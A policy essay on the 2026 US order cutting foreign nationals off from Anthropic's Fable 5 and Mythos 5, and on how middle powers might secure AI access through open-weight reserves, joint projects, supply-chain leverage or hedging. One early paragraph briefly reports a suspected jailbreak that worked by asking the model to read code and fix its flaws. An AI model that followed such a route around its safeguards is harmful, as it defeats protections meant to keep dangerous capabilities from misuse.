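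### How the United States cut off Fable 5

When Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it decided for itself which organisations could use the model, and foreign governments had no right to be included.

Two months later, on 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order applied inside and outside the United States and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department sent it. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) explains that Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality in real time, so the company switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

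The order gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic believed that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. It believed the method was to ask Fable 5 to read a program's code and fix its flaws. The company replied that other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. It also said that the British government's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch. Anthropic named no other foreign government as a tester, and Britain's help did not exempt British users from the order.

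After two weeks of talks, the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026). These were US organisations, according to *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 access* (Mitchell, 2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the order. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026).

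*The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) argues that the US government acted for domestic reasons and did not seriously consider its allies, who were "collateral damage". About a year earlier, Leicht's *The Awareness Gap* warned that the United States might restrict who could use its models or attach conditions to their use, although he thought the administration was not yet inclined to do so.

The cut-off was less severe than it could have been because Anthropic's other models kept working, so customers abroad could fall back on a somewhat weaker one. Switching to another American company would have protected them less than it seemed to. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), the government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

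### Who learns about a danger first?

A developer and its home government can also withhold what they know. On 2 December 2026, three US agencies warned that AI companies had made discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in current use (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that each had found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They mentioned no other government, and they are keeping their methods secret.

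Britain learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's cyber agency, confirmed that it was new and valid, but said the US National Security Agency (NSA) should answer questions about who had made it and why the details were secret. Even a close ally therefore relied on Washington for the news, and a country without such ties may have known nothing until the public warning.

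Keeping the details secret is reasonable because they would help attackers. The companies say the weaknesses do not affect the new US post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers and which any country can adopt. But a government that doesn't know which older methods are weak cannot tell which of its systems to replace first.

Suppose a ministry has 100 systems and can replace two a month, and five of them use a weak method. If it knows which five, it can replace them all within three months. If it doesn't know and replaces systems in random order, it will take about 42 months on average to reach the last of the five. A real ministry would start with its most sensitive systems, which would help, but those might not be the ones that use the weak method.

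Anthropic had handled an earlier discovery more openly. In July, it published new attacks on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and on a weakened version of a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so the company could publish the details for every government to read. Foreign governments are least likely to get the details when a discovery threatens systems they rely on.

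They may also not know how much the United States is holding back. According to *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* (Constantin, 2026), the news outlet Axios described the NSA's oversight of unreleased models as "a secret regulatory regime" and reported that the administration had rejected or pulled back several models.

### What did Vienna gain by reprinting foreign books?

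In the eighteenth century, the Habsburg government in Vienna tried to replace imported books by having local printers copy them. Much of the new literature in German came from Protestant cities further north, above all Leipzig. Empress Maria Theresa's government wanted to keep Austrian readers' money at home and build up a printing industry. It supported the Viennese printer Johann Thomas Trattner, who became court bookseller in 1751. Saxon publishers' printing privileges had no force in Vienna, and the government let Trattner reprint north German authors without paying them or their publishers.

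Trattner built one of the largest printing businesses in the German-speaking lands. The policy created work in Austria and gave readers cheaper books. Leipzig's publishers formed an association against reprinting in 1765, but they had no practical way to keep books from him, because he needed only one copy of a book to reprint it.

Reprinting also gave Austrian censors more control over these books, because the court's censorship commission, founded in 1751, could ask for changes before a Viennese printer reissued a text.

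It had no such control over books it refused to let anyone reprint. Readers still had to get those from abroad, and in 1777 the commission banned its own catalogue of forbidden books because people were using it as a guide to what to read. The supply of books to reprint also still depended on what authors elsewhere wrote. Cheap reprinting may have discouraged Austrian writing, since printers were expected to pay a local author but could reprint a Leipzig bestseller without paying its author.

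*Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an essay published on the OECD's AI policy website, compares training a model to writing a book and running the model to printing copies. By that comparison, a country that runs foreign open-weight models on its own computers is doing roughly what Vienna did.

### Running downloaded models at home

Downloading open-weight models is the cheapest way to guard against a sudden cut-off. The copies keep working, the developer has already paid for training, and the country needs only suitable computers and people who can run them. Since the best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, a ministry that kept one ready could have maintained most of its services in June with a modest loss of quality.

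Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) describes foreign open models as significantly better for middle powers than foreign proprietary ones, but still a form of dependence. A country that downloads open models relies on foreign developers to release new ones, and if they stop, the models it has will fall further behind each month. It also needs chips, which mostly come from American companies.

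How much a country needs the most advanced AI depends on the task. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo on a workshop held in June 2026, distinguishes uses for which "good enough" AI will do from those that need frontier models. A model that translates tax letters works just as well when a better one exists elsewhere, but one that looks for weaknesses in hospital software may become less useful if attackers have a stronger model.

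### What would a frontier model cost?

A group of countries could try to train its own frontier model. The OECD essay is optimistic about this, noting that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. It estimates that training a leading model today costs hundreds of millions of dollars and could cost several billion within a few years. Countries could share this cost and then each run the model on their own computers, so that sensitive data stayed in the country.

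Leicht's estimate is about $500 billion over four years:

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | $275–300 billion |
| Subsidies and payments to keep political support | $80 billion |
| Staff | $65 billion |
| Buying existing AI companies | $25 billion |
| Computing power until the new data centres open | $25 billion |
| Energy and grid improvements | $13 billion |
| Access to foreign coding agents | $3 billion |

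The two estimates differ so much mainly because the essay gives the cost of training a model, while Leicht gives the cost of creating an organisation that can keep training models. He argues that the final training run is a small part of the work, because researchers also need computing power for experiments and for the AI agents that now write much of a developer's code. The essay's lower figure would be the relevant one only if the countries already had such an organisation.

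They also disagree about how much computing power is enough. The essay relies on five European "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 chips each by 2027, or about 500,000 in total, while Leicht thinks a frontier project would need 3 million. Brookings reports that the first gigafactories are not expected to open until about mid-2028. Leicht admits that his figures could be well off, but the planned capacity would fall short even if the true need were a quarter of his estimate.

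He thinks the project could deploy a frontier model within about two years of its launch if things went well. In an interview with Reed, he estimated that every six months of delay would add around $100 billion to the cost. At that rate, if governments spent two years negotiating, the total would reach $900 billion.

The project would also depend on American chips throughout, and on American coding agents for at least the first year or so. Leicht expects the United States to object and to offer individual members good terms if they leave. He thinks the EU, Canada and Australia are the most likely members, and doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join. To discourage members from leaving, he would have them commit most of their money in advance and lose it if they withdrew.

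Leicht concludes that "in the real world, none of this will happen". Replying in *The Future's Not Set*, guywj praises the essay but warns that it could become an argument for doing nothing.

The warning seems fair, because Leicht also argues against the obvious compromise, a "fast follower" that stays a few months behind the frontier. He argues that if the United States withholds its best models, a follower will not be able to see what it is meant to copy, and second place will be of little use. If the United States keeps selling them, countries would do better to buy them.

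This leaves out temporary and partial restrictions like the one in June. A model a few months behind would be very useful during a 19-day restriction, even if it would be a poor substitute over ten years. But a country can already download such a model, so the June case is a better argument for keeping one in reserve than for paying for a national developer.

### A smaller project, and a large customer

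Brookings proposes "modular sovereignty", in which countries pool the parts of AI that need scale, such as large training runs, but keep control of how they use the results. This approach would focus on AI for factories, power grids, railways and hospitals, where buyers may care more about who controls a system than about its price. Japan's Noetra project, which has 44 investors, is developing models of this kind and aims to have one for robots around fiscal year 2030.

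Brookings calls its goal modest but expects the effort to cost several hundred billion dollars over several years, so it may not be much cheaper than Leicht's project. Its main advantage is that partial success would still be useful. For example, a reliable model for running a railway is useful even if American chatbots are far more capable. The effort would not remove the dependence on foreign chips, since Noetra plans to use about 27,500 from the American company Nvidia.

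Governments could pay for some of this by promising to buy the products. EU public authorities spend about €2 trillion a year on goods, works and services. If they committed 1% of that to AI systems from the coalition, suppliers could count on €20 billion a year, twice the public money offered for the gigafactories. But most of this budget has nothing to do with AI, and trade rules limit how far governments can favour particular suppliers.

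Pooled purchasing also needs someone to be responsible for the product. Airbus, the aircraft maker, was a company with capital and binding orders from customers. Gaia-X, a European project for shared cloud services, was run by a standards association with little capital and never produced a rival to the American providers. Both Brookings and the OECD essay use Airbus as a precedent, but Brookings gives more weight to how difficult Airbus was to build.

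The United States might oppose even this limited cooperation. Reuters obtained a draft State Department letter telling countries that membership of Pax Silica, an American-led supply chain group, was incompatible with "duplicative initiatives" that conflicted with US expectations. It is unclear whether the department sent the letter.

### Bargaining with part of the supply chain

A country that cannot build a model may control something that model developers need. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and South Korea makes much of the specialised memory that AI chips use. A government could trade such goods for guaranteed access to models, or threaten to withhold them if it lost access.

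Leicht prefers this approach to building a model. His fallback plan would also depend on it, because the coalition would threaten to stop supplying chipmaking machines and materials if the United States blocked its chip supply. Brookings thinks treating these goods as weapons would invite the confrontation a sensible strategy should avoid, and would rather both sides recognised that they need each other.

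Stanford FSI adds that a country may be able to use such leverage only once, because its customers will then look for other suppliers. That is a reason to threaten a cutoff rather than impose one. The French foreign ministry's threats worked on most Dutch editors, though the ministry seldom carried them out. A threat to stop selling chipmaking machines is harder to believe, since carrying it out would also hurt the country making the threat.

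Few countries have a company like ASML, and creating one takes decades. Chatham House advises countries to focus on one or two areas where they are already strong and to block foreign takeovers of important companies. It considers Google's 2014 purchase of the British AI company DeepMind a major strategic loss for Britain. Stanford FSI suggests that India could bargain with its data and Brazil with its energy, but sees no clear leverage for countries without such assets.

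### Relying on one power or several suppliers

A government can instead try to become a valued partner of one of the two host countries. The United Arab Emirates did this by offering money, energy and sites for data centres in return for access to American models and infrastructure. Chatham House considers this approach fast and stable, but dependent on the larger power's continued willingness to help. The June order called that willingness into question, because it covered citizens of allied as well as rival countries. Chatham House advises writing the terms of access into an agreement, including when the partner may suspend access, and this advice now looks more important than it did in February.

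Hedging means using several suppliers, as Japan does. It protects a country only if the suppliers are unlikely to fail together. A bank that has contracts with two American developers can still use one if the other goes bankrupt, but a single order from the US government could cut off both. Keeping a downloaded Chinese model as a backup to an American service protects the bank better against such an order, although it may make both governments suspicious. The bank would also have to test its system on both models and keep staff who could switch between them.

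*The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) argues that middle powers can compete best at adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. This could bring large benefits, but it also makes losing access more harmful, because a hospital that has reorganised its work around a model cannot easily go back. A country that follows this advice therefore has more reason to pay for a reserve.

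The table compares the options. Some of the costs and delays are only rough judgements.

| Option | Cost | Delay | Remaining dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run open-weight models locally | Computers and staff | Weeks or months | Foreign chips, and developers who keep publishing |
| Joint frontier project | About $500 billion over four years | At least two years after launch | American chips, and American coding agents at first |
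| Specialise in part of the supply chain | Varies by industry | Often decades, unless the industry exists | Foreign models |
| Align with one power | Investment and political concessions | Short | The decisions of one government |
| Hedge among suppliers | Repeated testing and integration | Months | Several suppliers, perhaps under one government |
| Pool purchasing | Mostly money already budgeted | Years to agree on rules | The suppliers' models and chips |
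| Pool testing | Low, if many countries share it | Months or longer | Developers' permission to test closed models |

Pooled testing gives small countries independent information about AI models, but unlike the other options, it does nothing to secure supply. If a good testing team costs $20 million a year, ten countries could share it for $2 million each. The team could examine any open-weight model without permission, but it would need the developer's cooperation to see more of a closed model than an ordinary customer does.

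### Would a domestic model be safer?

A country that built its own frontier model would become a host. It could inspect the training, order changes before release and punish the developer, none of which it can do to a company in California. No foreign government could switch the model off, although a ban on chip exports could stop the country from expanding or replacing it.

But the country might not want to use these new powers. In Leicht's plan, governments own much of the developer and may push local companies to use its models. A finance ministry that had spent $100 billion on the project would be reluctant to delay a release because of a worrying test result. Geneva likewise let the reprint of the *Encyclopédie* continue when one of the reprint's publishers sat on the governing council.

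Leicht expects a publicly funded developer to have some safety advantages. It would have less need to compete for consumers, so it could avoid products that are addictive or put children at risk. This is plausible for the early years, but he also wants the developer to eventually sell its models around the world, which would bring back the commercial pressure.

Most of the dangers inside the country would remain if it trained its own models. A bank that uses a model to judge loans would have to run the same tests on a domestic one. Criminals could keep using foreign models or downloaded ones. Attackers abroad could carry on as before, and they would have another developer to steal a model from.

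Stanford FSI found that debates about sovereignty mostly concern dependence and economic power, and rarely cyberattacks, biological threats or AI agents that escape control. The US government justified the suspension of Fable 5 by citing the model's danger, but other countries mainly worried about America's power to switch the model off.
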